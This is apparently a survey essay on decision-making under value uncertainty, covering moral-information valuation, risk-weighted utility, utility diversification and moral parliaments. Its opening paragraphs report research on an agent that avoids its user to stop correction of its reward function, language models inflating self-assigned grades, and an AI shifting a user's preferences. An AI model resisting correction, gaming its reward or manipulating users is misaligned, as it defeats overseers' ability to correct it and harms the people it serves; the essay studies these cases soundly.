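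The paper also describes agents that judge future outcomes by their current reward function. One agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Its user will correct the reward function if they meet. If the agent considers that the correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. An agent designed to ignore that effect doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns the general approach of judging outcomes by the current reward function into a practical training method.

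Experiments with language models have since produced a simple case of rigging. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), some models graded their own answers and received those grades as rewards. Their rewards quickly rose to nearly the maximum, but their accuracy often stayed low. Models whose grades did not affect their rewards showed no comparable inflation, which suggests that self-grading is harmful mainly when it controls the reward.

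A more basic difficulty is that a person's goals may change while an agent learns them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100, but after it changes him, he rates each further exposure at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will therefore influence him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

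Using only his original preferences is not a reliable solution. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there. The system could instead rely on the preferences people would have had without it, which is much like relying on the envelope that nobody has tampered with. That does not help Derek either, and it rules out helping people improve their preferences.

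Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their own most cautious proposal allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard.

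## 2014 to 2021: how much moral information is worth

A person who doubts her own values can investigate them, but this takes money or years that she could use for something else. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in his 2014 doctoral thesis valuing moral inquiry the way decision analysts value a market survey. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord develop the method in *Moral Uncertainty*. They define moral information as anything that ought to change someone's credence in a basic moral claim, whether an argument, an intuition or an experience, so the method does not depend on any theory of what moral facts are.

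### A foundation that is unsure about hens

In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, provides one extra year of healthy life for every $100. For the same $100, campaigns for cage-free eggs let 3,800 hens live outside cages for about a year each. She is 99% sure that keeping hens out of cages has no moral value, and gives the remaining 1% to the view that doing so for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. A healthy human year has the same value on both views, which gives them a common scale.

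The bed nets bring 100,000 healthy years. If hens matter, the egg campaign is worth 3.8 million, but at a credence of 1% its expected value is only 38,000, so she should fund the bed nets.

Suppose she could learn for certain whether hens matter. The answer has a 99% chance of leaving her decision unchanged and a 1% chance of making her switch, which would gain the equivalent of 3.7 million healthy years. The answer is therefore worth 37,000 healthy years, which would cost $3.7 million to gain by buying bed nets. If she pays this on top of the $10 million, she spends 27% of the total on the answer. If $10 million is all she has, she should pay up to $2.7 million and give away the rest. The share is the same for any budget because the benefits of both grants are proportional to the money.

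MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also consider an inquiry that may give her the wrong answer, since no philosopher can offer her certainty. She could read the literature on animal ethics and find out which side has the better arguments.

| How often philosophical argument is right | Chance that it favours the hens | Her credence in the hens if it does | Value in healthy years | Share of a fixed budget |
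|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | 37,000 | 27% |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | about 23,000 | 18.5% |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | about 3,000 | 2.9% |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0 | 0 |

(Without rounding, the share in the second row is closer to 19%.)

Among 1,000 foundations in her position, hens would matter for ten. If argument is right 90% of the time, it would favour the hens for nine of those ten and, wrongly, for 99 of the other 990. Hens would therefore matter for only nine of the 108 foundations that switched to the egg campaign. All 108 should still switch, because an 8.3% chance of 3.8 million healthy years is worth far more than the bed nets' 100,000. At 70% reliability, an argument favouring the hens would raise the egg campaign's expected value only to about 87,000, so she would fund the bed nets whatever she read. The inquiry is worth something only if its reliability exceeds about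 73%, just as the order book was worth consulting only if it was right more than 60% of the time.

The price also depends heavily on her starting credence. If she gave the hens 0.1% instead of 1%, the full answer would be worth 3.6% of a fixed budget. At 2.6%, where the two grants tie, it would be worth 49%. At 50%, it would be worth less than 3%, because she would already be funding the egg campaign and would lose comparatively little if that turned out to be a mistake. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord took their cost figures from real charities but invented the credences. Their example shows that moral information can be worth a large part of a budget, and they complain that foundations almost never buy any. A typical foundation picks a cause, such as education, and tries to do as much as it can within it.

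The reliability of philosophical argument is the hardest number to estimate. As a rough substitute, they suggest that someone who has done ethical research look at how many months it took, how often it changed her mind, and how much better her decisions became. In a footnote, they discuss the philosopher Christian Tarsney's objection that such changes of mind may show overconfidence instead of learning. They agree that people often react too strongly to new moral arguments, but reply that self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

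They add that philosophers are much more likely than the general public to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. If the head of the foundation already knows this, she should raise her credence that the hens matter morally before she does any reading, and then calculate the value of reading from that higher credence.

### Sixteen years of ethics

Their other example measures the value of moral inquiry in time. Sophie, a bright student from a poor family, could become an aid worker and save 100 lives in developing countries, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives, each by 30% of the value of saving a life. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter 100 times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they matter equally. She treats the value of helping her family as the same on both views.

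If saving a stranger is worth 1 on the partial view, the legal career is worth 0.3 × 22 × 100 = 660. The aid career is worth 100 on the partial view and 10,000 on the impartial one, which averages 595, so she should become a lawyer. Learning the truth has a 5% chance of changing her mind, in which case she would gain 9,340. The answer is worth 467, or about 28 years of legal work at 16.5 a year. If she has only 40 working years, she should be willing to spend 41.4% of them (a little over 16 years) on finding out.

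Sixteen years of study is only the break-even point, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord distinguish what the information is worth from the time it takes to get. She might learn most of what she needs in a few years, after which another decade of study might add too little to be worthwhile.

They also warn that people usually achieve more late in their careers, when they have experience and influence, and that a long period of study takes years off the end. It may also close off some careers altogether. Sophie should therefore give up time that would have produced 41.4% of her total impact, which may be much less than 41.4% of her time. They still think that a large sacrifice can be worthwhile. If someone could do ten times as much good by knowing more, studying for half her working life would be worthwhile even if 80% of her impact would have come in the second half. She would keep the half that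 produces the other 20%, and ten times that is twice what she would have achieved without studying.

### What it costs to wait

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord end their book by suggesting that humanity's greatest priority may be to work out what matters most. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill concedes that this may sound self-serving coming from a moral philosopher, but he thinks the conclusion follows from taking moral uncertainty seriously and believing that moral philosophy can make some progress.

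For a whole civilisation, the main drawback of inquiry may be delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that each year people delay settling space wastes resources that could have supported enormous numbers of lives. But those resources will last for billions of years, while extinction or a permanently bad society would lose nearly all of their value. He calculated that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. If a good future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years.

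Several philosophers have since proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity postpones irreversible projects, such as settling other star systems, until it has a better idea of what is valuable. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2021), collects the durations they have suggested. Toby Ord proposed centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a million-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to about 50.05%, because it would use up only 0.1% of a billion-year future.

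That calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong while people think. If each year carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a reflection of 10,000 years. Supporters therefore want humanity to make such risks very low first. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity can do this without making momentous and irreversible choices. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, people might have to make decisions for the sake of safety, such as those about global governance and cognitive enhancement, that the reflection was supposed to inform.

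Hanson worries instead that ordinary social change adds up, within decades, to changes that would be impractical to reverse, and that preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. He also argues that people would get used to a static world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If the stopping rule required a strong consensus, any small group could keep the reflection going, possibly forever.

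Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something while they wait. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a world without competition might be worse at finding the truth, and notes that Japan made no great advance by shutting itself off under the shoguns. Moral discovery might not need competition, but some moral questions, such as the value of autonomy or love, seem to depend on experience of how people live. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that more thinking probably isn't enough, because people are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. It proposes a long effort to correct such flaws before anybody builds extremely powerful technologies. The foundation's case supports part of this argument, because if moral argument were right only 70% of the time, the foundation's head would gain nothing from reading it but a great deal from making it more reliable.

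How harmful delay is also depends on the values used to judge it. About 60 million people die each year, and nearly everyone now alive would die during a century of reflection. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers what would be best for these people if AI far more capable than humans could greatly extend and improve their lives. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He stresses that his paper leaves out the impersonal view, which gives priority to reducing existential risk.

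So a century of reflection uses up a ten-millionth of a billion-year future on one view and almost everything of value on another. People would have to decide how long to reflect while still unsure about one of the main questions they were reflecting on.

### Rita and the oracle

The valuations in this section so far assume that the agent should maximise expected value. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, asks what happens when the agent doubts that too.

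The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rival to expected utility that allows rational people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Harris adapts an example from her work. Someone can have either two separate coin flips, each for a free coffee on a different day, or one flip that decides on which of the two days he gets a coffee. Both offers bring one coffee on average, but the second guarantees it, and he would pay a few cents for the guarantee.

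Risk-weighted expected utility can justify his choice. Let the possible utilities be *u*₀ < *u*₁ < …, from worst to best, and let *p*ᵢ be the chance of getting at least *u*ᵢ. The value of an option is then

$$u_0+\sum_{i\ge 1} r(p_i)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}).$$

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of its probability. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. Russell uses *r*(*p*) = *p*², so a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement's value.

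Rita has a sticker worth 32 to her. She can keep it, or give it up for a coin flip that wins her a mug worth 96 on heads and nothing on tails. The gamble has an expected utility of 48 but a risk-weighted utility of 0.25 × 96 = 24. Rita knows that either expected utility theory or risk-weighted utility theory is correct, and thinks each equally likely.

An infallible oracle offers to tell her for free which theory is correct. After asking, she will gamble if the answer is expected utility and keep the sticker if it is risk-weighted utility. Asking therefore gives her a 25% chance of 96, a 25% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 32, which has an expected utility of 40 and a risk-weighted utility of 0.75² × 32 + 0.25² × 64 = 22.

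| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Average of the two | Each theory applied only where it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Asking is worse than gambling according to both theories, and it ranks last of the three options by their average. Good's theorem does not apply, because it covers only agents that are certain to go on maximising expected utility, and Rita may learn that she shouldn't. Combining the two theories in another way, such as by a vote or by following the more probable one, does not help, because any rule that ranks one option above another whenever all the theories agree will put gambling above asking.

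Russell traces the problem to what the average includes. Expected utility assigns a low value to asking because Rita would then sometimes keep her sticker. But she would keep it only if expected utility were the wrong theory, in which case the value it assigns should not matter to her. He therefore applies each theory only to the cases in which it is true. If expected utility is correct, Rita will gamble after asking, which is worth 48. If risk-weighted utility is correct, she will keep the sticker, which is worth 32. The average is 40, so Rita should ask.

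MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord make the same correction without comment when they count the egg campaign as worth 3.8 million healthy years after the foundation learns that hens matter. If they had instead scored the whole plan of asking and then giving on each view, the plan would be worth 99,000 on the view that hens don't matter, because of the 1% chance that the money goes to hens, and 137,000 on the other view. The weighted average is 99,380, so the foundation would turn down a free answer, because giving without asking is worth 100,000. The naive agent in the cake-or-death case made this error when it scored its future choices by its present credences.

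### Some weight for every theory

Russell proves that if an agent always values an oracle's answer when it could affect the agent's choice, the agent's overall ranking of options must combine the rankings of all the theories it has any credence in, each applied only where that theory is true. If an option becomes better according to one of these theories and no worse according to the others, it must become better overall.

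An agent that values oracles therefore can't ignore any theory completely. If the theory it finds most likely ranks two options equally, and every other theory it considers possible ranks the same one higher, the agent must choose that one. This rules out following only the most probable theory, or only the theory that is in fact correct. But the result doesn't require the agent to weight theories in proportion to their probabilities, and it allows an unlikely theory to matter only as a tie-breaker.

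If the agent also values partial answers, such as learning that one of several theories is false, its overall ranking must be a sum with one term for each theory. It can no longer use some theories only as tie-breakers, or combine the theories in a risk-averse way. The agent also values learning which way of combining theories is correct, but it does not need a further rule for averaging over those ways.

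### Why risk-averse agents can refuse evidence

Russell explains that free evidence can mislead, and that a risk-averse agent may be unwilling to take that risk even though the evidence might help.

In the wire example, an agent that uses *r*(*p*) = *p*² values making only paperclips at 0.6² × 100 = 36, so it divides its wire evenly, which guarantees 50. Suppose somebody offers it the careless copy of the order book, which is right 65% of the time. If the copy reads "paperclips", the agent's credence in paperclips rises to about 0.74. Making only paperclips is then worth about 54, so the agent switches to that. If the copy reads "staples", the agent keeps the even split.

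Before it looks, the agent therefore faces a 39% chance of 100, a 47% chance of 50 and a 14% chance of nothing. The risk-weighted utility of this prospect is 0.86² × 50 + 0.39² × 50, or about 44.6, which is less than the 50 it can have for certain. It should refuse the copy, and would give up nearly 11 units of wire to avoid reading it. The copy would do no harm if the agent could commit to ignoring what it read. The agent would accept the original order book, because an 80% chance of 100 has a risk-weighted utility of 64.

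Good's proof fails here because it treats a plan's expected utility as a sum of separate parts, one for each result. Risk-weighted utility can't be split this way, since an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among all the others. The agent's position is worth 54 after one entry and 50 after the other, but only 44.6 before reading either. Buchak holds that agents like this can be rational, although Russell notes that she finds this consequence "somewhat unpalatable".

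Risk aversion can also lower the most an agent should pay for an answer. If the head of the foundation applied *r*(*p*) = *p*² to her doubt about hens, the 1% chance of gaining 3.7 million healthy years would count for only 370 years. The most she should pay for perfect information would then fall from 27% of her budget to less than 0.4%.

### Rico's coins

An agent can run into this problem without being sure that risk aversion is rational. In Russell's last example, Rico is undecided between expected utility and risk-weighted utility, each applied only where it is true. He can choose a guaranteed 23 or a gamble whose outcome depends on two fair coins and on which theory is correct.

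| Correct theory | Both coins show heads | Only the first shows heads | The first shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted utility | 96 | 0 | 32 |
| Expected utility | 23 | 23 | 23 |

If expected utility is correct, the gamble is worth 23, the same as the sure amount. If risk-weighted utility is correct, the gamble has the same odds as Rita's visit to the oracle and is worth 22, so Rico should take the sure 23.

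He can also look at the first coin before he decides. If it shows heads, he faces an even chance of 96 or nothing, which has a risk-weighted value of 24, and if it shows tails, he is certain of 32. Both are more than the sure 23, so he will gamble whatever he sees, while an expected-utility maximizer remains indifferent. Looking therefore amounts to taking the gamble, which he currently ranks below the sure amount, so he should refuse to look.

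Rico's credence in risk-weighted utility can be as small as he likes, because expected utility ranks his options equally at every step, so risk-weighted utility determines his choice. If he always values answers about decision theory, he must let risk-weighted utility break these ties, and he then has to turn down free evidence about a coin. Russell concludes that always valuing normative information conflicts with always valuing empirical information, as long as risk aversion might be rational.

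He sees three ways to respond. People could stop insisting that answers about decision theory are always worth having, give such answers priority over facts, or accept that it is sometimes rational to avoid either kind of information. He doesn't know which is right.

Russell notes that an agent can value both kinds of information without this conflict if it is unsure only how good the outcomes are and is certain that it should maximise expected utility. The agent with the wire is in this position, and so is the foundation as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe it.

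### When to accept free information

Harris calls arguments like theirs heuristic and looks for a condition that would make free information safe to accept even for someone who is unsure how to weigh risks. In his example, an agent might learn that the correct decision theory is Worse, which ranks her options exactly as she does now but gives each a lower value. Learning this would make her prospects look poorer without improving any of her choices.

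His condition rules out such results. Let *v*(*a*) be the value the agent now gives to action *a*, and let *v*ₘ(*a*) be the value she would give it after receiving message *m*. Then for every message she might receive,

$$\max_a v_m(a)\;\ge\;\max_a v(a).$$

In words, her best option after any message must look at least as good to her as her best option does now. Harris proves that if this condition holds, free information never has negative value for her, provided she never values a prospect above its best possible result or below its worst. If the condition fails, some agents who meet the same proviso, such as one who judges every prospect by its worst possible result, should refuse the information.

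Many useful inquiries fail the test because ordinary bad news can make every option look worse. By Good's theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility should still accept them. An inquiry that passes the test may also not be worth paying for. Harris points out that an agent who considers only the worst case may refuse to pay even one cent for a complete answer, which he finds absurd.

The careless copy of the order book passes, and so does Rico's coin. With the copy, the risk-averse agent's best option is worth 50 before it reads and either 54 or 50 afterwards, so by Harris's theorem it should accept the copy, although it should refuse by the earlier calculation. The results differ because Harris scores an inquiry by the value that the agent's best option will have once it knows the result, which is never below 50. The earlier calculation used the amount of wire that ends up in the right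 product, which may be zero. A risk-averse agent therefore has to decide whether to rely on the valuation it will have after reading or on the one it has now.

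## 2014 to 2026: when serving several possible values beats backing one

An agent that can't afford an answer may still have a better option than betting everything on its best guess. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, imagines designers who must give a very capable AI system its goal. They believe that the value of the world is proportional to the number of duck-like things in it, but they don't know whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If they pick one meaning at random, there is a 50% chance that the system fills the world with worthless objects. If they give it a utility function that counts both, it may find a structure that satisfies both almost as well as a specialised one would satisfy either. (It probably wouldn't be a duck.)

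Bostrom calls this utility diversification. He thinks it would be even better for designers to tell the system to value whatever "duck-like" really means, because the system would then have a reason to find out before acting. But that goal may be too hard to specify, so diversification is his fallback.

His case is strongest for values that limited resources can nearly satisfy. A system that controlled whole galaxies could satisfy such a value with a small share of them, so giving human values some weight matters more than excluding other values. If none of the added goals is harmful, the worst result is some wasted resources. The designers still have to define each candidate value as well as they can, since combining vague goals does not make them clearer.

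### When a compromise pays

An agent that combines candidate values into a mixture won't necessarily compromise between them. With constant returns, the agent with the wire still does best by making only paperclips, which scores 60, while an even split scores 50.

Diminishing returns change this. Suppose that *p* units of paperclips are worth 10√*p* if paperclips are right, and likewise for staples. All 100 units in the right product are still worth 100, but the first few matter much more than the last few. The agent should divide its wire so that one more unit adds the same expected utility in either use:

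$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{p}}=\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{s}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{p}{s}=\frac{0.6^2}{0.4^2}=2.25.$$

The shares are proportional to the squares of the credences, which gives about 69 units of paperclips and 31 of staples. This division is worth 83.2 if paperclips are right and 55.5 if staples are. On average it is worth 72.1, while backing the favourite is still worth 60.

A value that is easy to satisfy is a more extreme case. Suppose paperclips again have constant returns, but a customer who wants staples needs only 10 units, which would be worth the full 100. The agent should make 10 units of staples and 90 of paperclips, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 100 = 94.

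Compromise can also be better than backing one value under constant returns if one product serves both purposes. If the agent can make a clip that is 90% as good as whichever product is right, it gets 90 for certain. Such a clip beats backing the favourite as long as it is more than 60% as good as the right product.

All these figures are illustrative, and a real agent might not know how quickly returns diminish. If it assumes constant returns when the square-root curve is correct, it gets 60 instead of 72.1. If it assumes the square-root curve when returns are constant, it gets 53.8 instead of 60. In this example, the agent loses about half as much by compromising too much as it does by compromising too little.

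### What compromise does to the case for investigating

An agent with a good compromise between its possible values has less to gain from learning which one is right, but it may be willing to give up more wire to find out.

| Situation | Best plan without an answer | Expected utility | Gain from a free, complete answer | Most wire worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | All paperclips | 60 | 40 | 40 |
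| Dual-purpose clip | All clips | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Staples easily satisfied | 90 paperclips, 10 staples | 94 | 6 | 10 |
| Square-root returns | 69 paperclips, 31 staples | 72.1 | 27.9 | 48 |

With the dual-purpose clip, many inquiries are no longer worthwhile. A free look at the order book, previously worth 20, is now worth nothing. No entry could raise the agent's credence in either product above 0.9, so the agent would make the clip whatever it read. The best inquiry on the smooth curve from the section on stopping gave an expected utility of 85.1, but the agent can now get 90 without inquiring.

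With square-root returns, the answer adds less utility than with constant returns, but the agent should give up as many as 48 units of wire for it instead of 40. When all the wire goes into one product, the last units add little utility, so the agent loses little by giving them up. If it knows the right product, it gets a utility of 72.1 from 52 units, the same as it would expect from dividing 100 units without knowing. On the smooth curve, an agent with square-root returns should use about 13 units on inquiry, compared with 10 for an agent with constant returns.

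Weak evidence also becomes useful. A single interview with a factory worker was worth nothing under constant returns, but an agent that divides its wire adjusts the division after every answer, as Ramsey assumed. One interview uses one unit of wire but still raises the agent's expected utility from 72.1 to 73.0. The agent therefore begins the inquiry even if it considers the value of only one question at a time.

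The largest share of its wire that an agent should spend on finding out which candidate is right is 1 minus the highest credence with constant returns, and 1 minus the sum of the squared credences with square-root returns. With *n* equally likely candidates, both limits equal 1 − 1/*n*, which is half the wire for two candidates and 90% for ten. The same limit holds for any curve of diminishing returns that all the candidates share, because an even split puts 1/*n* of the wire into the right product, and an agent that knows the answer needs only that much to do equally well.

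### When backing the likeliest candidate is harmless

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that it is sometimes harmless for an agent to pursue only the candidate value it thinks likeliest. This policy seems to invite the problem described by Goodhart's law, that pursuing a stand-in for a goal too hard tends to defeat the goal itself. In his example, a robot can move one square left or right each turn. It has a credence of 50.1% that it should spend its turns in the left square and 49.9% that it should spend them in the right one, and it can't learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there.

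Even someone who cares only about turns in the right square should want the robot to stay in the square it favours, if they don't yet know which that will be and each is equally likely. Moving back and forth would be worse for them because the robot would waste turns in between. Still, it seems unfair that a difference of 0.2 percentage points leaves the right square with no turns.

Armstrong says real cases differ from this one in several ways. The robot's two goals exclude each other and are equally easy to achieve, so pursuing the more likely one is the same as maximising the mixture, but this isn't true in general. An agent that considered only its most likely candidate would ignore the dual-purpose clip and get 60 instead of 90.

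The agent may also initially give the correct utility function too little credence, or leave it off its list of candidates, because learning methods often favour simple goals and human values are probably complicated. Armstrong considers this the most important difficulty. Maximising the mixture does not solve it, because the mixture uses the same faulty credences.

The right goal may also be harder to achieve than its rivals. For example, raising a variable labelled "flourishing" may be easier than the difficult work of helping people flourish. An agent with a long list of candidate goals will tend to focus on the few that are fairly likely to be right and easy to score highly on. Armstrong proposes putting the candidates on comparable scales, although he notes that every standard method of doing this introduces small distortions.

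Finally, the designers may have left out diminishing returns. Armstrong changes the robot's rewards so that its next turn in a square counts for 1/(log *n* + 1) after *n* turns there. These returns diminish very slowly, but if the robot also discounts future turns, its best policy is to keep going back to both squares, whatever its credences, as long as neither is zero. Armstrong thinks this omission is much of what people fear about single-minded optimisers. Doubling the friendship in a world, for example, does not make up for removing all the fun.

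Whether the robot compromises also depends on the available options. If it can reach a square worth 0.7 to the left-hand goal and 0.5 to the right-hand one, it goes there, because the average of about 0.6 is higher than the 0.501 it would expect from the left square. But it would also choose a square worth 1.5 to the left-hand goal and −0.1 to the other, which averages 0.70. When the candidate goals conflict like this, a small difference in credence can lead the agent to do active harm by the standards of the less likely goal.

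In a comment on Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah points out that the argument assumes an agent that can't learn more about its goal. If the agent can learn more, acting at once on either the most likely candidate or the mixture is almost always a mistake, and Armstrong agrees.

### Comparing candidates that share no scale

Each of these calculations needs a common scale. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a rule for moral theories that don't share one. It treats each theory's best available option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this gives too much power to theories that sort all options into two classes. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism, on which the extremes are saving ten billion lives and forcing ten billion people to live in agony, and 1% in a theory that forbids all lying. If the rule covers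 every possible option, lying to a murderer to save her family is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first, so even 1% credence in the second theory means she mustn't lie.

They propose giving every theory the same variance instead. The variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The agent divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, weights them by its credence in that theory, and adds the results across theories. If someone had multiplied the staple function by ten, the division would cancel that factor.

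Suppose the theory against lying permits 50 of Sophie's 100 options and forbids the rest. The two groups are then two standard deviations apart. If utilitarianism scores 98 options about the same and puts one at each extreme, its extremes are about 14 standard deviations apart. The prohibition therefore counts for a seventh of what it did under Lockhart's rule. But saving one family would still count for almost nothing compared with the prohibition, so whether Sophie may lie depends on how rare the extreme options are.

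MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend scaling theories' scores to have equal variance as the best way to give equally likely theories equal say. They measure a theory's say by its distance from a theory that ranks all options equally, which is the standard deviation of its scores. Another argument starts from complete uncertainty about the agent's credences. Slightly raising the credence in one theory would then improve decisions by that theory's own standard, and only equal variance makes this improvement the same for every theory.

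One objection is that the result depends on how the agent counts its options. In one example, two theories each have a variance of 54 across four options. If the agent splits one option into two that differ in no important way, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. One reply is to give each option a size, which is divided between its parts when the option is split. This solves the counting problem, but the agent needs a way to assign the sizes.

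They recommend equal variance only when there is no fact about how the theories compare. If one theory does imply higher stakes, rescaling it would throw away information the agent needs.

### A parliament of theories

Another approach avoids a common scale. In a blog post, Bostrom (2009) described a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. He presented it as a metaphor that was not exactly correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the parliament more definite rules. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The delegates' false belief gives large groups a reason to bargain with small ones, without the risk that an option with hardly any support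 will win.

In the wire example, there are 60 delegates for paperclips and 40 for staples. Suppose returns are constant and the dual-purpose clip is 55% as good as the right product. The agent that maximises expected utility makes paperclips, since 60 is more than 55. But one delegate from each side can agree to switch both their votes to the clip. By each delegate's own standard, this trades a 1% chance of 100 for a 2% chance of 55, which is slightly better. If 40 pairs make this deal, the clip gets 80 votes and wins. No delegate has to compare paperclips with staples, so multiplying one of the functions by ten would not change the result.

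At 45%, no pair of delegates would make the deal. Newberry and Ord suggest that a compromise may sometimes be right even then, if each of the other options is barely acceptable under one of the theories. For the delegates to choose it, they would have to prefer a moderate result to a gamble with a better average.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a bargain. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for bargains, maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If the agent weights the parties by its credences, and both would get nothing without an agreement, it divides the wire 60 to 40 whatever the scale. On the example's original scale, this division is worth 52 with constant returns, 8 less than backing paperclips. With square-root returns it is worth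 71.8, almost as much as the best division. An agent that expects diminishing returns may therefore lose very little by not having a common scale.

The main objection to the parliament is that its choices can form a cycle. Suppose three equally likely theories rank three options as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. An agent that holds a separate vote on each choice can make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another series it could have chosen. Newberry and Ord note that a single vote on all of life's decisions would avoid this, but its result would be practically impossible to work out.

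### A candidate with enormous stakes

An unlikely candidate value can determine an agent's decisions if the stakes under it are high enough. Suppose the agent with the wire has a credence of one in a million that thumbtacks are the right product and that each unit is worth a billion. A unit of thumbtacks then has an expected utility of 1,000, compared with 0.6 for paperclips, so the agent turns all its wire into thumbtacks, even though it is almost sure they are worthless.

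The agent also has little reason to investigate, even though a complete answer would almost certainly change its plan. Using all the wire for thumbtacks has an expected value of 100,000, and the answer would raise this only to about 100,100, so the agent should give up no more than a tenth of a unit of wire for it.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss the extreme version, in which a theory treats telling a lie as infinitely bad. Doug could save ten lives by lying, and he gives such a theory a credence of 1%. The infinite loss outweighs everything else, so it seems he mustn't lie. But he should also give some credence to a theory on which letting people die is infinitely bad. Both options could then have infinitely bad results, and the calculation no longer ranks them.

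They reject the suggestion that Doug should give such theories no credence, since he can imagine evidence for them. Their main reply is that doubt about facts leads to the same problem, for example if there is a small chance of an infinitely good heaven, so whatever solves the problem for factual doubt should also work for moral doubt. They add that Doug could treat the theory as a ranking of options that doesn't specify how much better one is than another. He could also assume that it agrees with utilitarianism about how bad a lie is, but treats saving lives as infinitely less important. The ten lives then outweigh the lie by a finite amount under utilitarianism, and even a small credence in this comparison can be enough to justify lying.

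Another reply is to limit how much any candidate value can matter. Bostrom adds a second goal to a main one. Leaving out a small extra term and the case where *U*₁ is negative, his formula is *U* = *U*₁(1 + γ*U*₂), where *U*₂ always lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, the second goal can raise the total by at most 10%, so the agent would never give up more than about 9% of its main goal for it.

Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any way of valuing risky prospects has at least one of three defects. It may be reckless and give up a sure benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of something enormous. It may be timid and pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it may rank options intransitively, as the parliament can. Limiting utility leads to timidity, and the agent that makes thumbtacks is reckless.

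### Deals that depend on shared doubt

The compromises described so far take place within one agent, but two agents can also compromise with each other. Some of their deals are possible only before the uncertainty is resolved. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines such deals around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

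In its simplest example, one of two people will get 100 units of resources and the other 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. Each person's utility is the square root of what they end up with, so their expected utility is (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. If they agree in advance to share equally, each is sure to get 62.5 units, which gives a utility of 7.91. Once they know who will get 100, that person has no reason to share. Finding out before they can make the deal therefore lowers the expected utility of both, even if finding out uses no resources. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the information changes what the other person is willing to do.

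The same reasoning applies to rival powers. Suppose that the winner of a contest between the United States and China would control 10,000 units and the loser 1, and that each side's utility is the logarithm of its share. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the contest. A deal that gives each side 100 units leaves a surplus of about 9,800 to divide. If one side is 90% likely to win, the surplus is about 6,000, and at 99% it is under 900. The graph of the surplus against the odds curves downwards, the opposite of Ramsey's V, so any news about who will win lowers the surplus on average.

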